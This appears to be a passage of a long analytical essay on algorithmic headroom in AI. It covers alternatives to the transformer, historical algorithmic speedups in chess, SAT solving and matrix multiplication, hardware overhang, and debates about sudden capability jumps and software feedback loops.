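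*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models consistently outperform autoregressive ones when both train on a limited dataset for many passes, probably because each pass hides different tokens and so gives the model a new problem to solve. Loss can also be a poor guide when comparing different kinds of model. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that, among models with 1.7 billion parameters, one diffusion variant solved more grade-school maths problems than the autoregressive model despite having a worse loss.

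### Larger departures

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks models shouldn't predict raw data. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network compresses its input into a summary, and another predicts the summary of whatever is missing or comes next. The summaries can leave out details like the exact position of every leaf on a tree. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes a robot that used one version, V-JEPA 2, to move objects it had never seen.

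VL-JEPA, which LeCun and others published in December 2025, comes closest to a matched test. It answers questions about pictures and video by predicting a summary of the answer. It beat a standard model that writes out tokens, using the same vision network and training data but half as many trainable parameters. The test covered recognising and describing scenes, so it provides little evidence about reasoning or code. VL-JEPA's predictor is also built from transformer layers, so it is more an alternative to next-token prediction than to the transformer.

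Continual-learning designs keep changing their parameters after training. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues built a network that takes small gradient-descent steps on a text as it reads, storing the content in its parameters. Pretraining sets the starting parameters so that these steps will help. At 3 billion parameters, the model benefited as much from longer texts as a transformer with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. Training it was 3.4 times slower on short texts. The changes last only until the text ends, so the method can handle long documents but can't yet learn a job over months.

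Small recursive models save parameters by reusing them. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in 2025, has two layers and 7 million parameters. It takes a puzzle and a draft answer, updates a set of working notes several times, improves the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. It solved about 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series as the game test in the previous section. A network four times its size that answered in one pass solved 21 percent. However, the model trains on the puzzle types it will face and can do nothing else. Nobody has shown that the approach helps with open-ended text, where a model must also store knowledge.

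### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were held back in this way for decades. Researchers had worked out how to train them by the 1980s, but they took off only around 2012, when people began running them on graphics chips built for video games.

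Modern AI chips are best suited to multiplying large matrices. Wang and colleagues calculate that an Nvidia H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, and matrix multiplication uses each fetched number in many operations. A learner that fetched a new two-byte number for every operation or two would run at well under one percent of the chip's top speed. A close imitation of the brain might have this problem, because each synapse stores its own value and most synapses are inactive at any moment.

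The best learner for an H100 is therefore probably different from the best learner that some other machine could run. Algorithmic headroom includes only methods that run on existing chips, so a learner that needs other hardware doesn't add to it. But the hardware lottery can also lead researchers to overlook methods that would run well on today's chips after a few years of engineering. Networks with a fixed-size memory seemed obsolete in 2017, partly because chips had to run them one step at a time. It took years to find versions that run in parallel, and those versions are now used in most layers of some of the strongest Chinese models.

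### Near the best, or a narrow search

Halving the cost of training would save companies a lot of money, so they have good reason to look for a method that does it. They have searched hard among designs close to the transformer and found savings of at most a factor of two, with no change in the exponent. This is decent evidence that the transformer is close to the best among similar designs.

It is much weaker evidence about very different designs. Fair tests of rivals are usually small runs, which can easily miss an advantage that grows with scale. Wang's team stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in Grok 4's training run, and even Olmo Hybrid's run used only about 2.5 × 10^23. Nearly all the rivals also keep gradient descent and train on the same kind of text, so they don't test whether a chip could run something that learns as a child does.

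Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the search has been narrow. He said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" until everyone was doing the same thing, according to CTech. Investors have since funded other approaches. The Economist counted 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Some of them plan to use ordinary transformers, so less than the full $23 billion is going to different learners. The forecasting company FutureSearch doubts that the newcomers can compete when Google, Meta and xAI have trouble keeping up with the leaders.

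### The doubters

In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His doubt about scale looks much weaker now. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster a few months later, and in October 2026 the company published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. This doesn't refute him, because better methods contributed as well as bigger runs, but it is hard to deny that the results transformed mathematics.

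Sutskever's complaint about generalisation has held up better, because models still need far more text than a child does. By July 2026 he wanted scale too. SSI got access to ten times as much compute through a deal with NVIDIA (2026), and the announcement quotes him as saying "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI's product might be a model that updates its parameters as it reads. SSI had not released it by early December.

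LeCun has said, as quoted in the publication Transformer, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He has founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict the consequences of actions. His statement is untested if taken literally, because companies also added reinforcement learning. One of his older arguments has failed, though. In 2023 he argued that a model that writes one token at a time is doomed, because if each token has a chance e of being a fatal mistake, the chance of writing n tokens without one is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.1 percent and 10,000 tokens, that is about 1 in 22,000. Models now write proofs and programs far longer than that, because they can notice their mistakes and go back. LeCun's claims about the physical world are better supported. Transformer notes that Waymo's cars have needed hundreds of human lifetimes of driving to learn what a teenager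 learns in about 50 hours.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the same interviewer in September 2025 that language models are a dead end. He thinks they learn what a person would say rather than what would happen, and that they have no goal in the world by which to judge whether they are right. Reinforcement learning on programs and proofs partly answers this objection, because programs and proofs can be checked. He also objects that a deployed model doesn't learn from its own experience, which is still true of its parameters.

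David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and in 2025 he and Sutton wrote an essay predicting that AI would come to learn mainly from its own experience. Silver then left to run Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The best evidence for his approach is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from random parameters, with no human games. In self-play, one side normally wins each game, so even a beginner gets a useful signal. A random network gets no such signal from trying to write a legal contract, so the approach depends on finding something like self-play for tasks other than games.

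François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills, and he created the ARC tests to measure it. His company Ndea combines neural networks with a search over programs. He was once among the firmest critics of language models, but when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough. His definition still makes sense, but since GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, his tests no longer show people learning more efficiently than the best models.

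### The laboratories and the surveys

People who run the leading laboratories mostly expect the recipe to go further. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February 2026 that he still believed, as he first wrote in 2017, that compute, large amounts of good data and an objective that scales matter far more than clever methods. He thought models might not need to learn on the job at all. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants to push scaling as far as it will go, but suspects that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary.

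Events since then have mostly favoured this group. Zvi's *AI #193* reported that Anthropic had warned in a securities filing that it might be about to meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November the company said it had met that definition, based on what it expects from future models. However, faster progress within the recipe doesn't prove that the recipe can reach every human ability, and AI that speeds up research could also find its replacement. Both camps have a financial interest in their views, because the laboratories raise money on the promise that the recipe works and the start-ups on the promise that it doesn't.

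Academic researchers were much more sceptical, at least until recently. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those asked, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The wording leaves unclear whether reinforcement learning on long reasoning counts as a current approach or a new one. Respondents were self-selected, and most probably answered when reasoning models were only a few months old.

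Such opinions also change fast. A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than a similar survey had estimated a year earlier. The survey didn't cover which method would achieve this.

### How long a new method might take

Even if the doubters are right, the next advance may come soon. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has already. The usual form of the rule gives a chance of t / (T + t) that the next advance arrives within t years, where T is the number of years since the last one. For an advance as big as the transformer, T is 9, so the chance is 25 percent within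 three years and 50 percent within nine.

Alexander answers two objections. Good ideas may get harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown enormously, and AI is starting to help them. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time building up scale, and that scale now exists. He also expects companies to ignore new methods while the old one keeps improving, then to try whatever alternatives are available when it stops improving.

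The weak point is the choice of T, because the answer depends almost entirely on which past advance the missing one resembles. Alexander works out the middle two rows below, and the same formula gives the others:

| If the missing idea is as big as | Year | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
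| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

Nobody has built a learner as data-efficient as a child, so one might belong in any of these rows or in none. The hardware lottery also weakens the claim that companies could immediately run a new method on all their existing compute. They could do that only if the method ran well on chips designed for matrix multiplication, and past experiments would have been more likely to find such a method.

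## What happened with other algorithms

Scott Alexander's odds for the next big advance depend on which earlier advance it resembles. Machine learning has had only a handful of big advances, while other parts of computing have had hundreds. For many old problems, people can run an early algorithm and a later one on the same machine and see how much computation the early one wasted.

### Six fields and 113 families of problems

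Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers logic puzzles, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. In many of these fields, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much progress as faster hardware.

The cleanest data come from a regular contest in Boolean satisfiability, in which a program has to find true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions, or show that none exist. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. After two years, the best programs took 35 percent less time on average, on similar computers. Times fell faster on harder problems, by 24 percent a year where the best program had originally needed more than 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent a year where it had needed less than one second.

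Some of Grace's other cases look far more impressive. Software for mixed integer programming, which planners use for things like production schedules, roughly doubled in speed every year. But Grace warns that this field probably isn't typical, because people noticed it for improving so fast.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, reduced this bias by starting from textbooks. They took the 113 families of problems that the authors of 57 textbooks considered important and traced the fastest known exact method for each through more than 1,137 research papers. Just under half the families improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, because the first method needed exponential time and a later one didn't. How many beat hardware depends on the size of the problem:

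| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The share rises because most of these gains grow with n. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 at n = 1,000 and 50,000 at n = 1 million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM similarly grows with the size of the run.

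Sherry and Thompson found that the gains were large and rare. An algorithm family averaged only 1.44 improvements after its first method, over a period of eight decades for some families. Building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for fast lookups, took exponential time until 1971, when Donald Knuth cut it to n³ steps. That same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker cut it to n log n, and nobody has found a faster exact method since.

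Grace, by contrast, found fairly smooth progress on a scale of years. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Sherry and Thompson record only changes in how the number of steps grows with n, which can only come as jumps. Grace mostly records how well working programs perform, which programmers improve every year by tuning and combining ideas. Language models show both patterns, with a steady flow of small refinements and one big step in 2017.

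A long period without progress in a family of algorithms is less informative than it looks, because it can have several causes. Some existing methods are provably the best possible, some problems have attracted little attention, and others are so hard that no known method works well on them.

### Chess on a 1994 desktop

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 480 chips built only for chess and examined 200 million positions a second, according to *Chess*, a post on the programmer's blog Coding Horror.

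Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated the slowest computer that could have matched Kasparov at chess with better software. He simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and older programs or slowed-down copies of itself, limiting how many positions it could search. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions a second. The 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip released in 1994, could do 70 million. With software written 22 years later, a home computer could therefore have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did.

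The gap between Stockfish 8 and the older engines peaked at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. People had been writing chess programs since the 1950s, so this much capability can go unused even after decades of expert work. Hippke expects future algorithms to get a similar two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware.

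His results call for some caution. The gap shrinks on machines older than the 486, because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm. He also gave the simulated machines as much memory as a modern one, which a real 486 didn't have. And the best method on new machines isn't always the best on old ones. Neural chess engines can beat classical ones on current hardware, but on a 1990s Pentium, the neural engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as the classical Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000.

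A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that Stockfish didn't learn chess on the 486. Its developers refined it over years, using huge numbers of test games on much faster computers. The best learner, as defined at the start, has to begin without much ready-made knowledge, and Stockfish 8 contains a lot of it. So the experiment is good evidence that chips can run far better software than anyone has written for them, but much weaker evidence that a chip could find that software by itself with little computation.

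Hippke's experiment also tests only new software on old hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed also running a 1995 champion program on modern hardware. If the old program gained little from a modern machine, much of the software progress would consist of adapting programs to bigger computers. For one strong engine of the 2010s, doubling the search from 8,000 to 16,000 positions added 237 rating points, while doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added only 79.

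In 2020, Johannes Fichte and colleagues tested old and new satisfiability solvers on both old and new computers. According to Gwern, who keeps a list of software speedups, performance had risen about 2.5-fold since 2000, with hardware and software contributing about equally. New solvers on old computers slightly outperformed old solvers on new computers.

Oddly, algorithms and hardware often improve at about the same rate. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (Overcoming Bias) that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on the computers of the day, so faster machines let people try more of them. If that is right, a chip may be able to run much better algorithms that people can find only with much more compute than one chip provides, as with Stockfish and the 486.

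### Methods long thought to be optimal

A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965 programmers have used the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n operations for n data points. Many experts thought this was the best possible, and they had partial proofs. In one, Jacques Morgenstern tracked the largest determinant (a number computed from a square grid of numbers) that can be formed from the quantities a program has calculated so far. Each operation can at most double it. The transform has a determinant of n^(n/2), so a program needs at least log₂(n^(n/2)) operations, or ½ n log₂ n.

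The proof assumes that the program never multiplies by a constant larger than 1. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) points out that the proof also gives no useful bound if we rescale the transform so that its determinant is 1, even though this rescaling changes nothing important about the problem.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model, including a Fourier method that takes fewer than n log n operations. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), gives the count as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million points, that saves about three parts in ten trillion, far less than one operation. Seven weeks later OpenAI published a method that takes about n × √(log n) operations and proved that no method can take fewer in the standard model, in which a program may only add numbers and multiply them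 by fixed constants. For about a million points (n = 2^20), log₂ n is 20, so the saving is a factor of √20, or about 4.5, ignoring constant factors.

Several other bounds fell within the same two months. Multiplying two n-digit numbers now takes very slightly fewer than n log n steps. An Anthropic model supplied the main idea for faster solutions to two problems that had resisted improvement for half a century. One, called 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Ignoring constants, the savings at realistic sizes are:

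| Problem | Before | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform, a million points | n log n | n √(log n) | 4.5 times |
| Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | 3 times |
| 3SUM, a million numbers | about n² | n^1.9992 | 1% |
| All shortest routes, a million points | about n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% |
| Minimum spanning tree | slightly more than linear | linear | at most about 4 times |

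A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects a whole network with the smallest total weight. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a linear-time method for finding one that makes no random choices, and credited its main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published a method in 2002 that was provably as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, but nobody could work out how fast that was. Since a linear-time method exists, theirs must also be linear, which means the field had a best possible method for 24 years without knowing its speed.

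### Whether any of this speeds up real computers

So far none of these results seems to have made a working program faster. Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, and he didn't expect anyone to deploy the first Fourier method. The second Fourier method's factor of 4.5 is large enough to matter, but a more complicated method could easily lose a gain of that size to extra steps and slower memory access.

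Theoretical improvements in algorithms usually hold up when constants are counted. Sherry and Thompson counted steps with constants included for 65 percent of their algorithm families and found almost the same gains as the theory predicted. Their main exception is matrix multiplication. They know of no working implementations of a famous 1990 method or its successors, because the constants are enormous.

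Matrix multiplication matters most here because AI chips spend most of their time on it. The textbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the record was 2.371. OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October 2026, and in November it proved that no exact method can do better. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2.

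iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that, according to the November proof, any exact method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the textbook method. A faster exact method could therefore reduce the count by at most a factor of 2,000 at that size, and any real saving would be far smaller. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found a case where the 2.25 method is faster in practice. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the textbook method uses 64 multiplications and Strassen's uses 49. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

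### How far the comparison with learning goes

These problems have exact answers, so a better Fourier method produces the same output as the old one with less work. Every method still has to read all n inputs. For a million points, the old method took about 20 steps per input. Experts were wrong to think n log n was optimal, but even a perfect method could not have reduced the work by much more than a factor of 20.

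By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a network with 12 billion parameters takes about 72 billion FLOP for every token of text. The obvious lower limit is the few operations needed to read the token, which leaves room for a saving of about ten orders of magnitude. No proof sets a tighter limit on learning in general, since the known hardness results cover special problems and restricted kinds of algorithm. The new limit on matrix multiplication doesn't set one either, because a learner could multiply matrices approximately, multiply fewer of them, or use a different method entirely.

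Even for exact problems, proven limits are rare. On the way to the matrix result, OpenAI's model also proved that checking a list for duplicates takes more than a linear number of logic gates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, earlier proven limits for general circuits on comparable problems were only linear. Researchers had relied on conjectures instead. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that hundreds of papers had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a basic version of the satisfiability problem needs exponential time, before an OpenAI model refuted it in 2026. Without a proof, expert agreement that a method can't be beaten is therefore weak evidence, and for transformers there isn't even such agreement.

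Chess is a better model for learning than the Fourier transform because programs get a score instead of an exact answer, the score rises with compute, and no theorem establishes how well a given chip could play. Stockfish's advantage, two to three orders of magnitude at its widest, built up over about two decades. If the compute needed for pretraining has fallen threefold a year, language models gain three orders of magnitude in a little over six years. If so, either the recipe has already used up a gap as large as the one in chess, or learning started with a much larger one.

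The closest precedent comes from machine learning. In 2012 AlexNet cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest to 15 percent, while the other entries were at about 25. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun described it as his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks and an extremely efficient program for graphics chips. Training took about a week on a single machine, using chips that were already on sale and a basic method more than twenty years old. Grace's survey, published the following year, listed LeCun's email as anecdotal evidence and concluded that machine learning was making steeply diminishing progress in many areas.

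## Whether a large gap makes sudden jumps likely

A capability jump is an advance worth years of earlier progress that arrives in months or less. AlexNet is a small example. The argument that AI could make a much larger jump has four premises. First, a far better learner than the current recipe exists. Second, one discovery would close much of the gap. Third, that discovery would look unimpressive until nearly complete, so nobody would scale it up early. Fourth, the world already has enough chips to use it at full strength as soon as it works.

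If any of these is false, even a large gap can close slowly. Hundreds of small refinements could close a gap of three orders of magnitude, much as 82 of them produced the NanoGPT speedup. A method that showed promise early would attract money and chips while it was still weak, and people would see it improve.

Some of these premises have better evidence than others. Children learn from far less data than current models do, which shows that a better learner is possible, but not that a chip could run it. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best evidence that one discovery can account for most of the progress, although its measured gain depends on a long extrapolation. Because some gains grow with scale, a very good method could plausibly look ordinary in small tests.

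### Chips that are already there

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips large enough for a better method to take full effect at once. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about 2.5 years and 1,000-fold in about 7.5 years. A method that needed 1,000 times less compute would therefore give AI developers, more or less immediately, the same gain as about 7.5 years of building chips for the old method. A millionfold gain would match about 15 years.

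But AI progress doesn't come only from better chips. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year because companies also spend more, and better pretraining methods have added roughly another threefold a year. Effective compute has therefore grown about 15-fold a year, and at this pace a 1,000-fold gain equals a little over two and a half years of ordinary progress. It would still be a jump if it arrived within a few months, but a smaller one than the chip figure suggests.

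The overhang would be largest for the AI that Steven Byrnes expects, which would run on one gaming card. He thinks developers will manage to train it in a couple of weeks, using about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That would take about 165 gaming cards at top speed, which a small start-up could afford. Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle matches the arithmetic speed of about 7 million such cards, so its operator could run millions of these AIs as soon as one existed.

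A better method might also run inefficiently on existing chips. Suppose it needed 1,000 times fewer FLOP than a transformer but ran at 1 percent of a chip's top speed, while the transformer ran at a third. It would use only about 30 times less chip time, and developers would have to wait for new chips to get the rest of the gain.

### Thirty person-years of work

Byrnes makes the boldest case for a jump of this kind in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that the human cortex has and language models lack. He guesses that once a method built on this core does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. AI 2027, a well-known scenario, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the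 step to take at most two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run completing it in a week.

His main reason is that language models become useful early by imitating human text, which limits them to what people already know, while he expects a brain-like learner to behave more like AlphaZero and work its way up to human level from nothing. Byrnes's example is the children who grew up without a grammatical language and created Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on text with no grammar would not invent a grammar. In his view, anything that could keep a brain-like learner from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing any work that language models can't, so by the time it impressed anyone, it would be past all the obstacles to superintelligence.

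From there, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make copies and merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes also expects neuroscience to help. Once researchers roughly understand how the brain works things out, they could fill in the details from about 100,000 existing papers.

Besides the Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes has other answers to people who say that somebody would have found such a method already. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but lists ideas that could have come years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He adds that confusion about cause and effect lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. He tells people who expect language models to reach superintelligence first that these models never will, and that we will find out quite soon. He thinks little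 would change if language models discovered the new method themselves, because his concern is what happens after the discovery.

In July 2026 he also wrote that language models' long record of gradual gains, to the extent that it is real, comes from their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like learner wouldn't share.

Byrnes's range of 0 to 30 person-years is, as he says, a guess. His argument that the obstacles come early is more substantial, but it depends on the new learner getting little or nothing from imitation.

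### Why weaker versions might come first

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputed that in an exchange with Byrnes. He argued that researchers would build weak versions of the new method before strong ones and combine them with language models, so it would partly merge into the existing trend. People learn from other people too, and Greenblatt thinks a modified brain algorithm would do better if developers also trained it on 10^26 FLOP worth of the best human data, which would make it useful earlier and its rise more gradual.

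Byrnes doubts that such a mixture would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module in her head that made her repeat Bob's words would probably get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replied that language models already learn more from imitation than this example suggests, since training on random code makes them better in all kinds of other situations.

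Greenblatt also doubts that an algorithm with a simple core would take little work to develop. He noted that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers took many years to get this far. He expects the first useful versions of such an algorithm to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. If a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, they would need 10^27, twice the compute of Grok 4's training run. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

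Byrnes had cited AlphaZero as a system that takes a lot of work to reach skilled human level and very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimated how much compute the second step takes, measuring ability in standard deviations among human players. A skilled player might be two standard deviations above the median, and a system three standard deviations better than the best human would be about 7.5 above it. Systems of this type seem to gain two to four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute, so Greenblatt estimated that going from the first level to the second takes about 30 to 300 times more compute. Near the level of the top humans, he expects the gain in practice to be nearer 1.2 per tenfold increase. At that rate, the whole improvement would take almost 40,000 times more compute.

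How quickly developers could scale up 300 times depends on how much compute the first skilled version uses. If it takes 10^22 FLOP, the strongly superhuman version takes 3 × 10^24, which is less than GPT-4's training run, and several companies could train it immediately. If the first skilled version takes 10^27, nobody has 300 times more. With the largest runs growing fivefold a year, developers would need about three and a half years to reach that scale. So Byrnes and Greenblatt could agree about Go and still expect progress at very different speeds, because Byrnes expects the new method to start on a few chips and Greenblatt expects it to start on a huge cluster.

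Another reader argued that because evolution works by small steps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Byrnes replied that a half-finished version could be better than nothing without doing anything that language models can't. Someone else pointed out that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece, even though engineers improved steam engines gradually.

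Greenblatt's position draws heavily on *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2018. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes the economy a great deal. He predicted that world output would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in one year. Developers can make up for a poor algorithm with speed, scale and copying, so they would do this well before their algorithm was as good as the brain's.

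Byrnes replied that this can't be true of every ingredient. If progress is gradual, something has to let the method do impressive work while keeping it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of anything that would. Greenblatt suggests compute efficiency. He thinks researchers would take a while to get from 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient. They would be short of chips throughout, and buying more takes time.

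### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Part of this dispute is about how often technologies jump. In 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts published a survey of several dozen technological trends. They measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a hundred years of progress on some measure, and another 53 that were smaller or less clear.

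The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Others, such as the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge, were much bigger than earlier ships and bridges because somebody decided to build them that big. A developer that spends a hundred times more on a training run than anyone before makes this kind of jump without needing a new method.

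The survey can't be used to estimate how often jumps happen in an ordinary technology, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one. It does show that discoveries can produce jumps of the size that Byrnes expects. Nuclear weapons are the most impressive case, with a jump in energy per kilogram of explosive equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. That jump also had a physical cause, because a chain reaction has a threshold. If each splitting atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. Nobody has shown that learning methods have a threshold like that.

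### Many small gains in quick succession

A jump could come from many ordinary improvements instead of one discovery, if AI systems found them very quickly and each one made the systems better at finding more. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, traces this idea of a software feedback loop to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in 1966 that a machine more intelligent than humans could design even better machines. The loop needs a lot of headroom, and improvements that don't become hard to find too quickly, but it doesn't need a secret core of intelligence or a method that looks unimpressive at first.

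Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is very useful until it has cleared the low branches. After that, progress depends again on people with ladders, unless the robot gets taller. Algorithmic progress can therefore speed up sharply for a while without becoming self-sustaining.

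Economists summarise the strength of the loop with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast.

If r is 1, doubling efficiency takes as much research as everyone has done so far. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but the researchers are now twice as productive, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling requires only 41 percent more total research, and the researchers' extra speed more than makes up for the rising difficulty. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each doubling takes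 longer than the last, and progress gradually dies down unless people add more chips or researchers.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes four months, about half the historical doubling time for pretraining. It holds r constant and leaves out the growth of chips.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain (10 doublings) | Time for 13 orders of magnitude (43 doublings) |
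|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 years | hundreds of thousands of years |
| 1 | the same | 3.3 years | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months | 36 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months | 14 months |

With an r of 2, the first ten doublings take almost all of the time, and the next 33 take about two weeks in total. A loop that strong would run until something stopped it. The amount of headroom would then have little effect on how long the loop lasts, but an enormous effect on how good the final learner is.

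### Estimates of r and the cap on the loop

If research input and efficiency have both grown exponentially, r is the time research input takes to double divided by the time efficiency takes to double. Pretraining efficiency doubles about every 8.4 months. If research input doubled every six months, as compute budgets did, r would be 0.7. If it doubled every twelve months, because the number of good researchers grew more slowly than the budgets, r would be 1.4. These values fall on opposite sides of the critical threshold of 1, and nobody has a good measure of research input at the leading companies.

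In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software with longer records. Their estimates were about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability solvers, all with wide error bars. In a later simulation of the feedback loop, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a colleague drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range makes an accelerating loop slightly more likely than not, before accounting for other obstacles.

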